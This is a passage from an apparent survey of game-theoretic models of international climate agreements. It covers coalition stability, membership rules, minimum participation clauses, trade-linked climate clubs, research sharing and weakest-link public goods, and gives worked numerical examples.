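Even if Rubio and Ulph are right about coalition size, this does little to weaken the pessimists' case, because the ten states in the example would do nearly all of the abatement without a treaty. At the other end of the range, Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi found that members' welfare is close to its lowest level when the coalition is stable.

Models in which states choose only emissions or only abatement cannot separate the effect of cheaper abatement from that of greater damage. In *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza let states choose both how much to emit and how much of those emissions to clean up. The table gives their results for ten states when the coalition moves first. The welfare totals for states acting alone and for full cooperation follow from the same equations.

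| Slope of marginal clean-up cost relative to marginal damage | Stable coalition | Welfare, acting alone | Welfare, stable coalition | Welfare, full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.637 | 5 | 2,445 | 2,476 | 2,709 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 2,837 | 2,845 | 2,885 |
| almost 0 | 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Cheaper clean-up enlarges the coalition because it makes outsiders respond more to what members do. It also gives every state a reason to clean up without a treaty, and by the last row the treaty adds nothing. Greater damage can support large coalitions too, but if clean-up remains expensive, their members would need net emissions below zero, which the model does not allow. Diamantoudi and colleagues conclude that the pattern is not paradoxical.

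This explanation does not cover every model. In *Barrett's paradox of cooperation in the case of quasi-linear utilities*, Accinelli, Afsar and colleagues (2025) assumed diminishing benefits and a constant cost per unit. The FAO had listed that combination as giving no stable coalition, but Accinelli and colleagues used a different benefit curve. As they vary the curve's shape, the stable coalition grows from one player to all players. The ratio of welfare under full cooperation to welfare without any cooperation also grows without limit, so the coalition in their model is largest where cooperation matters most.

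Yet stable coalitions in this model can achieve only a small share of what full cooperation would. As the coalition grows, that share falls until about 37% of states have joined, then rises. It can remain small even when only one state is outside, though a stable grand coalition achieves all the gains. The inverse relation between gains and membership thus depends on the chosen equations more than the pessimists allowed, but their claim that stable coalitions leave most of the available gains unrealised holds up better.

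### Joining by chance, and trying again

Karp later questioned the models' assumptions about how states decide, rather than their cost curves. The usual models don't explain how identical states sort themselves into members and free riders. In *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, Hong and Karp (2012) instead had every state use a *mixed strategy*, joining with the same probability. They thought this was closer to real negotiations, whose outcome nobody knows in advance.

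Suppose there are twenty states in the yes-or-no model. Each state's restraint is worth 1 to every state, but the state that practises it gives up between 1 and 2. A coalition then needs only two members for restraint to be worthwhile. If exactly one other state joins, a state gains by joining too, because the coalition will then practise restraint. If two or more others join, they will restrain themselves anyway, so the state does better by staying out. In equilibrium, each state joins with the probability at which its expected gain from the first case equals its expected loss from the second.

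| Cost of restraint | Probability that each state joins | Expected members |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9% | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 30% | 5.9 |

The standard version of the model gives two members in all three rows. Hong and Karp found that chance usually makes matters worse, as in the first row, where the states will often fail to form any working coalition. But when states give up little enough by restraining themselves, expected membership exceeds the standard figure and rises with the gains from cooperation. They add that participation becomes high and free riding nearly disappears if the sacrifice is small enough. The last row suggests that it must be very small, because fewer than a third of the states are expected to join even when a state gives up only 1% more through restraint than it gets back from its own restraint.

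Karp and Sakamoto's main result is more hopeful, and it requires neither unusual cost curves nor sanctions. In their model, any member can reopen negotiations in each period, and a new coalition is then drawn at random from those that are stable. Members of a small, ineffective agreement abandon it at the first opportunity, since they might be free riders in the next one. A large agreement can last because a member that reopens it risks ending up in a small one. Patient states may therefore go through a series of short-lived, ineffective agreements before they reach one that lasts.

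States' expectations have to fall within a certain range, which Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism". If states are too confident that another large agreement will soon follow, members of the present one will leave, hoping to free ride on the next. If they have too little confidence, they will settle for a mediocre agreement when they could have held out for a better one, so pessimism about treaties could be partly self-fulfilling.

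This result depends heavily on what happens when one state leaves. In the standard example, the remaining members continue with slightly less abatement, but in Karp and Sakamoto's model, a single departure dissolves the whole agreement and all the states must negotiate again. But the other members of a large and successful coalition might well prefer to continue without the state that left.

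## The view that membership rules and the threat of collapse can hold a large coalition together

A coalition's stability depends on what a departing state expects the others to do. In the standard example with ten states, each member of the grand coalition gets 50. If one leaves, the result could be either of these:

| What the other nine do | The leaver gets | Each of the nine gets |
|---|---|---|
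| Carry on as a coalition of nine | 81.5 | 41.5 |
| Disband and act alone | 9.5 | 9.5 |

A state leaves if it expects the remaining members to keep cooperating without it, and stays if it expects the coalition to collapse. Grabisch and colleagues argue that this expectation entirely explains why some models produce small coalitions and others produce full cooperation. The usual stability test assumes that the remaining members keep cooperating. Tulkens contrasted it with an optimistic thesis, which assumes collapse.

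The threat to disband that the optimists rely on is not credible by itself, because the nine do far better by carrying on. It becomes credible only if the nine expect disbanding to lead to something better, or if a rule stops them from carrying on.

### The gamma-core

The optimistic view comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who can make binding agreements might divide their gains. A division is in the *core* if no group of players could do better by breaking away. With a public good, a breakaway group's payoff depends on what the other players do, so the definition must include an assumption about how they would respond.

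Older versions assumed that when a group leaves, the remaining states do whatever hurts it most. Chander (2003) objects in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* that this assumption makes the core very large. In a three-state example, it also requires one state to pollute without limit, even though a modest, fixed level of emissions is best for that state. In *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, Chander and Tulkens make a milder assumption, that the remaining states split up and each does what is best for itself. The *gamma-core* is the set of divisions under which no group would gain by leaving if the others responded this way.

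In the standard example, a breakaway group of k states gets M(k) per member. This is highest for a group of nine, at 41.5 each, which is less than the 50 each state gets under full cooperation. No group can gain by leaving, so equal shares under full cooperation are in the gamma-core. Chander and Tulkens proved that a gamma-core division also exists in a broader class of pollution games, although it may require payments when states differ.

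They defended their assumption by arguing that a group considering leaving is pessimistic and expects the others to arrange themselves in the way that is worst for it. This explains why a very cautious state would stay, but it gives the nine no reason to break up if that state leaves.

### When the others would rather wait

Chander later tried to supply that reason with an example of three identical states. Each gets 1/3 if all three cooperate and 0 if all act alone. If only two cooperate, they get 1/8 each and the outsider gets 3/8. A state therefore gains by leaving if the other two stay together, and they seem to have good reason to, since 1/8 is better than 0.

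But suppose splitting up brings all three back to negotiate, and they then agree on full cooperation. The two give up 1/8 now for 1/3 from the next period on. In Chander's game, this is worthwhile if they value a payoff in the next period at more than three eighths of the same payoff today. Chander concludes that models can rule out full cooperation only by assuming that states are short-sighted or very impatient, or by restricting how coalitions form. For instance, Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra's 1997 model lets coalitions split but never merge.

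*A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) relies on the same idea. States can sign one lasting agreement, or wait and negotiate again the next year. In the standard example, if nine states sign without the tenth, each of the nine gets 41.5 every year. If they wait, each gets 9.5 for one year and 50 a year afterwards, provided the tenth then joins. Waiting is better for them if their *discount factor*, the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff today, is above about 0.79. In that case, a state that refuses to sign gains nothing and only delays the agreement by a year.

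That calculation assumes everyone knows who will be in the coalition next time. Kováč and Schmidt also consider drawing the members at random in each round. Members of a small coalition then have a good chance of becoming free riders if they refuse to sign, so they hold out for a larger agreement. With a discount factor of 0.6, the stable sizes are six, seven and eight. At 0.9, ten is the only size that meets Kováč and Schmidt's condition for signing, although the states might also form no coalition.

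When states are patient, coalitions of many sizes can be stable, and which one forms depends on what states expect. In Barrett's yes-or-no model with b = 1 and c = 2.5, a coalition of three forms if the game is played once. If membership is fixed and the discount factor is 0.95, every size from three to 22 is stable under Kováč and Schmidt's condition. States that expect a coalition of 22 next year refuse to sign with only 21 today, while those that expect a coalition of three will sign with three.

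The results also depend on what the states can do while they wait. If the nine could cooperate for a year and then readmit the tenth, the tenth would get 81.5 for that year and 50 afterwards, so it would gain by leaving. Kováč and Schmidt avoid this by letting every state withdraw from talks on a short-term deal, which shrinks that deal to three members. The leaver then gets only 15.5 during the delay. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to such details and suggest that real negotiations may be too.

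Another problem is that the tenth state will join next year only if it still believes the nine will not sign without it. If it thinks they will eventually give in, it has reason to keep refusing, and the wait could last much longer than a year.

### When a leaver foresees further exits

Under *farsighted stability*, a state considering leaving a coalition looks ahead to the members that would remain once any further exits stop. This assumption lies between expecting the others to carry on and expecting them to disband. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, use the concept to bridge the cooperative and non-cooperative approaches.

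In the standard example, the calculation starts with a coalition of three, which is stable under the usual test. If a state leaves a coalition of four, the other three stay together. The leaver gets 15.5 instead of 14, so a coalition of four is unstable. If a state left a coalition of five, one of the remaining four would also leave, and the first state would again be outside a coalition of three. It would get 15.5 instead of 17.5, so it stays. The table continues the calculation for larger coalitions.

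| Members | Each member gets | Coalition left when exits stop | The leaver gets | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 2 | 11.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 15.5 | No |
| 5 | 17.5 | 3 | 15.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 22 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 7 | 27.5 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 8 | 34 | 5 | 29.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 41.5 | 8 | 65.5 | No |
| 10 | 50 | 8 | 65.5 | No |

The stable sizes are three, five and eight. A coalition of eight achieves 76% of the gain from full cooperation (308 of 405 units), compared with 12% for a coalition of three. The grand coalition still fails, because a state that leaves it expects only one more state to follow. With more states, the stable sizes continue to 12, 18 and 26, and the largest stable coalition always includes at least 70% of the states.

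These exact sizes all depend on how the tie at three members is broken. If indifferent states leave instead of staying, the stable sizes become two, four, six and nine.

A more serious weakness is that the chain allows for further exits but not for replacements. If one state leaves the coalition of eight, an outsider can foresee that it will get 29.5 if the coalition shrinks to five, but 34 if it joins and restores the coalition to eight. If it joins, the state that left gets 65.5 and is better off for having left. The threat of further exits therefore deters a state from leaving only if that state doubts that another will take its place.

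Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2015), in *International environmental agreements*, also allow groups of states to act together, and find that farsighted agreements can be much larger than those in some earlier models. In the standard example, the smaller stable coalitions would no longer be stable if outsiders could join together. Three outsiders facing a coalition of five could raise their payoffs from 29.5 to 34 by joining together, but the two outsiders facing a coalition of eight would lose by joining.

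Large farsighted coalitions are harder to sustain when emissions adjust over time. De Zeeuw (2008), in *Dynamic Effects on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, finds that they then survive only if the costs of emissions are unimportant compared with the costs of abatement. This restores some of the pessimism about large coalitions, since a treaty has less damage to prevent in such cases.

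Grabisch and colleagues model the path to an agreement as a sequence in which one state at a time joins or leaves. They consider only sequences that leave each state at least as well off as it would be alone. They credit each state with the change in the coalition's total payoff whenever it moves, averaged over these sequences. This generalises the *Shapley value*, a standard rule for dividing a joint gain, to cases where some states stay out. They also find that a cost of leaving can enlarge the stable coalition. In the standard example, with the usual test, that cost would have to be 31.5 to keep all ten states in.

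### Who may join and who may refuse

So far, any state could join a coalition without permission, a rule called *open membership*. Under *exclusive membership*, existing members can turn a newcomer away. Under *unanimity*, a coalition forms only if every state named in the proposal agrees. Francis Bloch, Sang-Seung Yi, and Michael Finus and Bianca Rundshagen studied how such rules affect which coalitions form. The table applies these rules to the standard example, assuming that a departing state expects no others to leave unless the rule itself dissolves the coalition.

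| Rule | Who may join | Who may refuse | Result for ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Any state | Nobody | One coalition of two or three |
| Exclusive membership | States the members accept | Existing members | One coalition of two or three |
| Unanimity, single vote | States named in the proposal | Any of them, which ends the agreement | Any size up to ten |
| Unanimity, successive proposals | States named in the proposal | Any of them, which then makes the next proposal | A coalition of two and another of eight |

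Exclusive membership makes no difference when there is only one coalition. A fourth member would raise the payoff of the existing three from 11.5 to 14, so they would welcome it, but the fourth state doesn't want to join.

A unanimity rule with a single vote produces the response that the gamma-core assumes. If one of ten states refuses, no agreement forms and that state gets 9.5 instead of 50. The threat of collapse is credible because the other nine have no chance to reconsider.

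Bloch's version gives them that chance. *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) notes that his game allows many coalitions to form. States make proposals in turn, and a coalition cannot change once it has formed. In the standard example with ten states, two form a coalition first. The other eight then form a single coalition, because any smaller one would leave its founders worse off. The first two get 66 each and the eight get 36 each. The ten achieve 80% of the gains from cooperation, but every state would prefer to be in the pair.

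Kováč and Schmidt point out that the United Nations talks that led to the Paris Agreement required unanimity, since every member country had a veto. But a veto over one text does not prevent the other states from signing a different one. A unanimity rule supports a large coalition only if it also prevents such separate agreements.

### Several agreements at once

If states can sustain only coalitions of three, they could form more than one. In the standard example, a second coalition of three raises the gain from 12% to 24% of what full cooperation would add. With a hundred states, it raises the gain from only 0.12% to 0.24%.

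Osmani and Tol examined two agreements in Barrett's model with diminishing benefits. Besides the usual stability tests, they required that no member gain by switching to the other agreement. They found that two agreements work far better than one when there are few countries and environmental damage is high. A VoxEU column on their later work explains why the number of countries matters. When there are many, a small agreement leaves nearly all of them acting alone and a second one hardly changes that, but when there are few, two agreements can include most of them. The column suggests negotiating among the twenty or so largest emitters, since emissions would then fall even if they split into two or three treaties.

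With no limit on the number of agreements, ten states under open membership can form two coalitions of three and two of two, a stable arrangement that achieves 32% of the gains. Exclusive membership, which lets states veto newcomers, now has some effect. It can sustain three coalitions of three with the tenth state alone, which achieves 36%. A member of one of the threes would gain 0.5 by leaving to form a pair with the tenth state, but the tenth would lose 3.5 and so would veto the move. For a hundred states, the best stable arrangement under open membership achieves only about 4%.

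Small agreements might also serve as steps towards a large one. In *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026), groups that have already signed agreements can sign a wider one that contains them, as when regional carbon markets link into a global market. Forming an agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers, but a single member can end it, along with every larger agreement built on it.

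Heitzig proves that once a global agreement forms in this model, no state ends it, no matter how much states value the future. If one state did, the whole agreement would lapse and every state would return to the earlier arrangements. A state that would gain from this would not have signed. The temptation to free ride therefore arises when states are deciding whether to join, rather than after they have joined.

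The states are certain to reach a global agreement if there are only three of them, if they care little about the future, or if they have less at stake in how the gains are divided than each stands to gain from full cooperation. Otherwise they might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. Heitzig found a four-state case in which two pairs alternately form and dissolve, but that result relied on a weaker test of which moves are worth making. Under the final version of the test, no such cycle can follow a fixed schedule, but it is not known whether one can occur at random.

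Patience has opposite effects in the two models. Patient states in Kováč and Schmidt's model reject small agreements and wait for a large one. In Heitzig's model, a patient state loses little by delaying agreement to seek a better share of the gains. Heitzig also assumes that states can make payments of any size to one another, and much of the case for reaching a global agreement fails without such payments.

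### Minimum participation clauses

States can write the threat of collapse into the treaty. A *minimum participation clause* provides that a treaty binds nobody until a stated number or set of states has joined. If the clause requires ten members and nine have signed, the tenth gets 50 if it signs and 9.5 if it doesn't. Its signature is *pivotal*, meaning that the treaty takes effect only if it signs. The other nine are in the same position, because the treaty needs all ten signatures.

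The clause also protects states that sign early, since they have no obligations unless enough others sign. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes such clauses as a response to uncertainty about other states' willingness to cooperate. But a state's signature brings the treaty into force only when exactly one more is needed. If a state expects several others to refuse, it sees nothing to gain by signing, and the treaty can fail because everyone expects it to.

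States that plan to free ride by not signing a treaty may still support a minimum participation clause. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, explains why with a three-stage game. States first choose the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The result is a coalition of some but not all states, held together by the clause.

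In the standard example of ten states, an outsider gets a payoff of 15.5 when three states cooperate and 65.5 when eight do. A state that expects to stay out should therefore favour a clause that requires many members, as long as the treaty can take effect without that state. States that do not know whether they will be members have reason to require all ten to join, because the average payoff is then 50, compared with 45.5 for nine members and 40.3 for eight.

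The main objection is that states can rewrite a clause that fails. Suppose the clause requires ten members and one state refuses to join. The other nine can sign the same treaty with a minimum of nine and get 41.5 each, instead of 9.5 without a treaty. If the tenth state foresees this, it expects 81.5 from staying out and has no reason to sign. The gamma-core has the same problem, and Barrett raised a similar one when he required punishments to be renegotiation-proof.

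A clause could still work if replacing it took long enough. In this example, with a discount factor of 0.95, a state would accept up to eleven years without any treaty in return for 81.5 a year afterwards. So the clause would work only if the nine could not agree on a new minimum for more than eleven years, or preferred to keep waiting for the tenth.

Chander cites the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as some evidence for the all-or-nothing expectation, because it can take effect only if all current and potential nuclear powers join. The treaty shows that states sometimes write such clauses, but not that the remaining states would stop cooperating if one refused. In the January 2005 version of the paper, Chander also asked whether the other states would implement or abandon the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, after the United States refused to join. The protocol's entry clause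 did not require US participation, and the protocol took effect the following month.

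## The view that trade, technology and other linked issues can win participation

Under *issue linkage*, states tie treaty membership to benefits or penalties on another matter, such as trade or research, so that a state that stays out loses something the members keep. This threat is narrower than the threat to let the whole treaty collapse, which is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt every member.

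In the standard example, suppose each member also receives a benefit worth x that outsiders do not get. A member of a coalition of k states then stays if M(k) + x ≥ O(k − 1), which works out as

**x ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2**

The linked benefit must match what a member would gain by leaving, which is 1.5 units in a coalition of four and 31.5 in a coalition of ten. A penalty of the same size on outsiders would work equally well. These amounts are large relative to the gains from cooperation. When ten states all cooperate, each gains 40.5 units, so the linked benefit must be worth 78% of that gain. With a hundred states, the figure is 98%.

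Linkage can still require little of member states, because they don't have to create a new benefit. They can threaten to withdraw an existing one, such as access to their markets, and if the threat works they never have to carry it out. The hard part is finding a threat that members would be willing to carry out and that outsiders could not easily answer with their own.

### Banning trade with outsiders

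Suppose trade between any two states is worth 4 units to each, and treaty members agree to trade only with one another. A state that left the coalition of all ten states would save 31.5 units but lose trade with the other nine, worth 36 units, so it stays.

The ban has this effect only when the coalition is already large. A member of a coalition of six has five trading partners, and if it leaves, it can trade with the four states already outside. It loses 4 units of trade but saves 7.5, so it leaves. Once seven states have joined, every outsider does better by joining too. In a 1997 model, Barrett therefore combined trade sanctions with a minimum participation clause, so that enough states join together for the threat of sanctions to keep them in without members ever having to restrict trade.

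The members must also be willing to impose the ban, and in the example they would not be. If one state left the grand coalition, each of the other nine would lose 4 units by refusing to trade with it and would gain nothing. Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that leakage, the movement of production abroad when members cut back, can solve this problem. A ban on trade with outsiders stops that movement and protects what the members' restraint has achieved. Leakage ordinarily makes free riding worse, but here it gives members a reason to impose the ban.

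Barrett's main example was the Montreal Protocol, which bans trade in ozone-depleting substances between parties and non-parties. The treaty also includes a threat to restrict products made using those substances, which its members had never needed to carry out when Barrett wrote in 1999. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties threatened to restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. Nearly every country joined the protocol, though the trade measures were not the only reason. By Barrett's account, industrial countries would have wanted to ban the substances anyway, and the treaty paid developing countries' compliance costs. The trade ban may break the world trade rule against discrimination, but no country had complained by then.

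Such a ban would be much harder to apply to climate change. Making almost any product causes emissions, so sanctions might have to cover almost all trade. Barrett also thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions from making each traded good. Eichner and Pethig (2015) tested the threat of an embargo numerically, in a world economy with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the climate damage they suffer. Depending on the parameters, the threat was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases it would have held a global agreement together if it had been credible, but members would not have wanted to carry it out. Payments among members could make the threat credible in some of these cases.

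### Tariffs and the climate club

A tariff can be more credible than a ban because it can benefit the country that imposes it. When a large importer taxes foreign goods, foreign sellers have to accept a lower price, and the importer keeps the revenue. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) bases a proposal on this effect. Club members would maintain a minimum carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into making them.

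Nordhaus simulated the club with 15 regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. A coalition counted as stable only if no group of regions could gain by changing their membership together, a stricter test than usual. Without a tariff, no region joined. Even the coalitions of two or three in the standard example disappeared, because the club's carbon price is set to suit the whole world rather than the few regions that might join first.

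| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | Result with tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

With a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, the United States, for example, would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. If the other high-income countries have joined and the tariff is 4%, staying out costs it $15.6 billion a year in tariffs, while joining lets it gain $36.7 billion a year by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. After subtracting the $8.2 billion, joining leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

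Most of that incentive comes from taxing other outsiders, so it shrinks as they join. But Nordhaus estimates that even when every other region is a member, leaving would cost the United States $10 billion a year with a tariff of only 2%, which is more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

The club fails at $100 because the incentive to free ride grows with the stakes while the tariff penalty stays the same. A large country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own when the club's price is $25, and $10 when it is $100. The second gap is four times as wide, and the cost of closing it is more than four times as high, but the tariff does no more harm than before. The same problem arises in the standard example, where keeping a tenth member takes a linked benefit of 31.5 b²/c. If abatement becomes twice as valuable, that benefit has to be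 four times as large. Linkage can overcome the pessimists' result, but a penalty of fixed size is less effective when more is at stake.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. His proposal includes amendments to trade law that would authorise the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but states would first have to agree to those amendments, and countries that expect to pay the tariffs have a reason to refuse.

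In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) dropped this assumption. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. Club members trade freely with one another and set the trade taxes on outsiders that benefit members most. Outsiders respond with the trade taxes that benefit them most. The club's penalties are heavier than Nordhaus's, equivalent to a tariff of about 17% on a typical product other than energy. A group of founders starts the club, and the other countries then decide whether to join. For each group of founders, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which all the other countries would join.

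| Founders | Highest carbon price per ton | Cut in global emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

So a club can survive retaliation, at least if its founders buy enough of the rest of the world's exports. When the EU and the United States are the founders, close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey join first. Each new member increases the penalty on the remaining outsiders, and India and Australia join last.

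The model's weak point is its assumption that the founders follow the club's rules. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour checked that each founder ends up better off than under present policies, but not that it would be worse off if it left. In Carraro and Siniscalco's terms, the club is profitable for its founders but may not be stable. This matters most in the last row of the table, where the founders include China, which produces more than a quarter of the world's emissions. The model gets its best result partly by assuming that the three largest emitters do not free ride.

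Tariffs cut emissions much less when they are not conditional on membership. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also examined carbon border taxes, which charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them. When each country sets these taxes in its own interest, they reduce global emissions by only another 1.3%, or 3.4% of what full cooperation would add. The effect is small because most emissions come from goods and services that seldom cross a border, and because a foreign firm has little reason to cut its emissions if the tax depends on its industry's national average.

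Casey, Meng and Rudik, in *Are carbon tariffs climate policy*, are more favourable to such taxes. They find that a US carbon tariff on selected industries would cut global emissions by half as much as the tariff combined with a domestic carbon tax. The tariff would also raise US welfare, which supports the idea that a country would willingly impose one. But US emissions would rise, so the country collecting the tariff would not be restraining itself.

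Other recent work tries to fit such penalties into the existing trade system. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, propose making market access depend on carbon pricing. They find that the countries that benefit most from trade agreements also generate more trade-related emissions, so the threat of losing access would be strongest where there are more emissions to cut. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a surcharge of at most 10% on imports from non-members, exempting products that help reduce emissions. Members would also put high tariffs on carbon-intensive imports from non-members and commit to net-zero emissions by 2050. Nordhaus found that tariffs of up to 10% work well for emissions cuts of 9% to 36%, a far less demanding goal than net zero.

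### Sharing research only with members

Members can also offer outsiders a new benefit for joining. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco proposed linking an unstable environmental agreement to a profitable and stable agreement on research. Unlike cleaner air, the results of joint research can be a *club good*, which members share and can deny to others.

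Sharing research can win participation only if little of it leaks out. Outsiders that can copy a new technology get much of the benefit without joining. A state that leaves also keeps what it has already learned, so the remaining members can deny it only future results.

Withholding research may hurt members less than banning trade, especially if the research gives their firms an advantage over foreign competitors. But the same advantage can make members want to keep others out. Carraro and Siniscalco later pointed out that this advantage shrinks as more countries share the technology, while each additional partner contributes less to the research. Members may therefore stop admitting applicants before the coalition reaches its largest stable size. The states outside then include some that want to join but cannot, as well as free riders.

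In the standard example, when a tenth state joins a coalition of nine, its abatement and the members' own response make each of the nine 8.5 units better off. They would turn it away only if sharing the technology with it reduced each member's payoff by more than that. But if the tenth state is an excellent research partner, the nine might prefer to work with it even if it refused to cut its emissions, in which case their threat to exclude it would not be credible.

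### The threat of a short agreement

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) describes how technology can hold a coalition together without trade sanctions or exclusive research. In the paper's model, states both emit and invest in green technology. The treaty limits emissions but lets each state decide how much to invest.

This gap creates a *hold-up problem*. A state that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. States foresee this and invest too little before they negotiate. A longer agreement encourages investment by putting off the next negotiation.

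If one expected member stays out, the others can sign a long agreement without it, or sign for a single period and expect it to join next time. If they choose the short agreement, every state invests only as much as it would without a treaty, and the absent state suffers from the higher emissions. This makes staying out less attractive. If the effect is strong enough, all the expected members join at the start and sign a long agreement, so the hold-up problem never arises.

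In Harstad's simplified version, a state that stays out of a coalition of ten for one period saves 31.5 units, as in the standard example. If the discount factor is 0.9 and investing in green energy costs as much as doing without energy, the state loses about 36 units from the lost investment, so it joins. The saving and the loss both grow roughly with the square of the coalition's size, so the threat of lost investment can hold together much larger coalitions than the usual threat of a small cut in abatement can.

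The table applies Harstad's formulas with the same discount factor.

| Cost of green investment relative to using less energy | Largest stable coalition |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 |

When investment is expensive, states do little of it, so losing it is a weak penalty for staying out. When investment is very cheap, pausing it harms the remaining members so much that a large coalition would sign a long agreement without the absent state. The threat to pause investment works best between these extremes. Even then, smaller coalitions can also be stable, so the outcome depends on how many members states expect the coalition to have.

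The threat is credible within these limits because the remaining members choose the short agreement for their own benefit. They also take nothing from the absent state, so it has nothing to retaliate against. But as in Kováč and Schmidt's model, they must expect that state to join in the next period.

The result also implies that a less complete treaty can attract more members. If the treaty could set investment as well as emissions, the hold-up problem would vanish and the coalition would shrink to three members.

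Later models suggest that this result holds only under narrow conditions. Harstad reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the timing so that short agreements no longer caused a hold-up problem, the coalition was small again. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly states can build the technology. If they can install cheap equipment soon after each negotiation, they don't need to invest beforehand, so a short agreement is no threat to them. Helm and Schmidt found that participation can also be low if states invest before they decide whether to join.

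## The view that some agreements are coordination problems, and whether AI restraint is one

A state that leaves a treaty usually keeps most of what the remaining members provide, so members look for trade penalties or shared research to keep it in. With some public goods, though, a member that doesn't do its part loses the benefit too. If one village neglects its stretch of a dyke, the flood reaches every village behind the dyke, including that one. On this view, the small-coalition result applies only to public goods for which contributions add up. For other kinds, a treaty may only have to assure each state that the others will do their part.

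### How contributions combine

Economists had traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of the parties' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. Economists now call the rule that relates contributions to supply the good's *aggregation technology*. Todd Sandler applied the idea to international problems, and Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, explained why deflecting an asteroid, eradicating polio and limiting climate change give states different incentives. In the table, qᵢ is state i's contribution and Q is the amount supplied.

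| Technology | Formula | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ | Cutting emissions |
| Weakest link | Q = the smallest qᵢ | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | Q = the largest qᵢ | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Threshold | The benefit arrives only if q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≥ T | Avoiding a climate tipping point |

Suppose each of ten states can act at a cost of 2, and full success is worth 5 to every state. A state that acts when the effort succeeds gets 3 under every technology, but its payoff from stopping differs from one technology to another.

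| Technology | Payoff if it acts | Payoff if it stops | What a treaty must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: each state that acts adds 0.5 to everyone's benefit, and all ten act | 3 | 4.5 | Overcome free riding |
| Weakest link: all ten must act | 3 | 0 | Assure each state that the others will act |
| Threshold: seven must act, and exactly seven do | 3 | 0 | Settle which seven act, and assure them |
| Best shot: one state acts for all | 3 | 0 | Settle who acts |

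When the benefit depends on the sum of all states' efforts, a state gains by stopping, and no coalition of more than five is stable. When it depends on the smallest effort, the weakest link, "all act" is an equilibrium because a state that stops loses the whole benefit. "None acts" is also an equilibrium, because a state that acts alone loses 2 and gains nothing. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*. Every state prefers that all act, so a treaty only has to make each state confident that the other nine will act, and doesn't need to punish anyone.

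In the best-shot case, the state that acts gets 3 while the other nine get 5, so each would rather another state acted. A review of *Why Cooperate?* notes that such goods can go undersupplied for this reason even when one country would gain by paying the whole cost. Hirshleifer found that undersupply is worse for best-shot goods, and milder for weakest-link goods, than for goods whose supply is the sum of all contributions. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experimental results consistent with this.

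However, a weakest-link good does not guarantee a coordination game. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a case in which the last infected country would not gain from eliminating the disease. In the ten-state example, this happens if acting costs one state 6 instead of 2. That state would refuse, depriving the other nine of 3 each. They could pay it a little over 1 in total to act and still be far better off.

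### When the states are unequal

In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016) examined this problem with states that choose how much to contribute. Each state has a level it would choose if all the others matched it. If the states are identical, they all prefer the same level and need no treaty, provided they settle on the best of the available equilibria. Caparrós and Finus concede that large groups often fail to do this in experiments.

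When states differ in how much they want to contribute, the state that wants to contribute least sets the level for all. A coalition can raise that level only by including this state and asking it to contribute more than it wants. The state then leaves, so no coalition that improves on the outcome without a treaty is stable unless states can pay each other. When they can, at least one such coalition is always stable.

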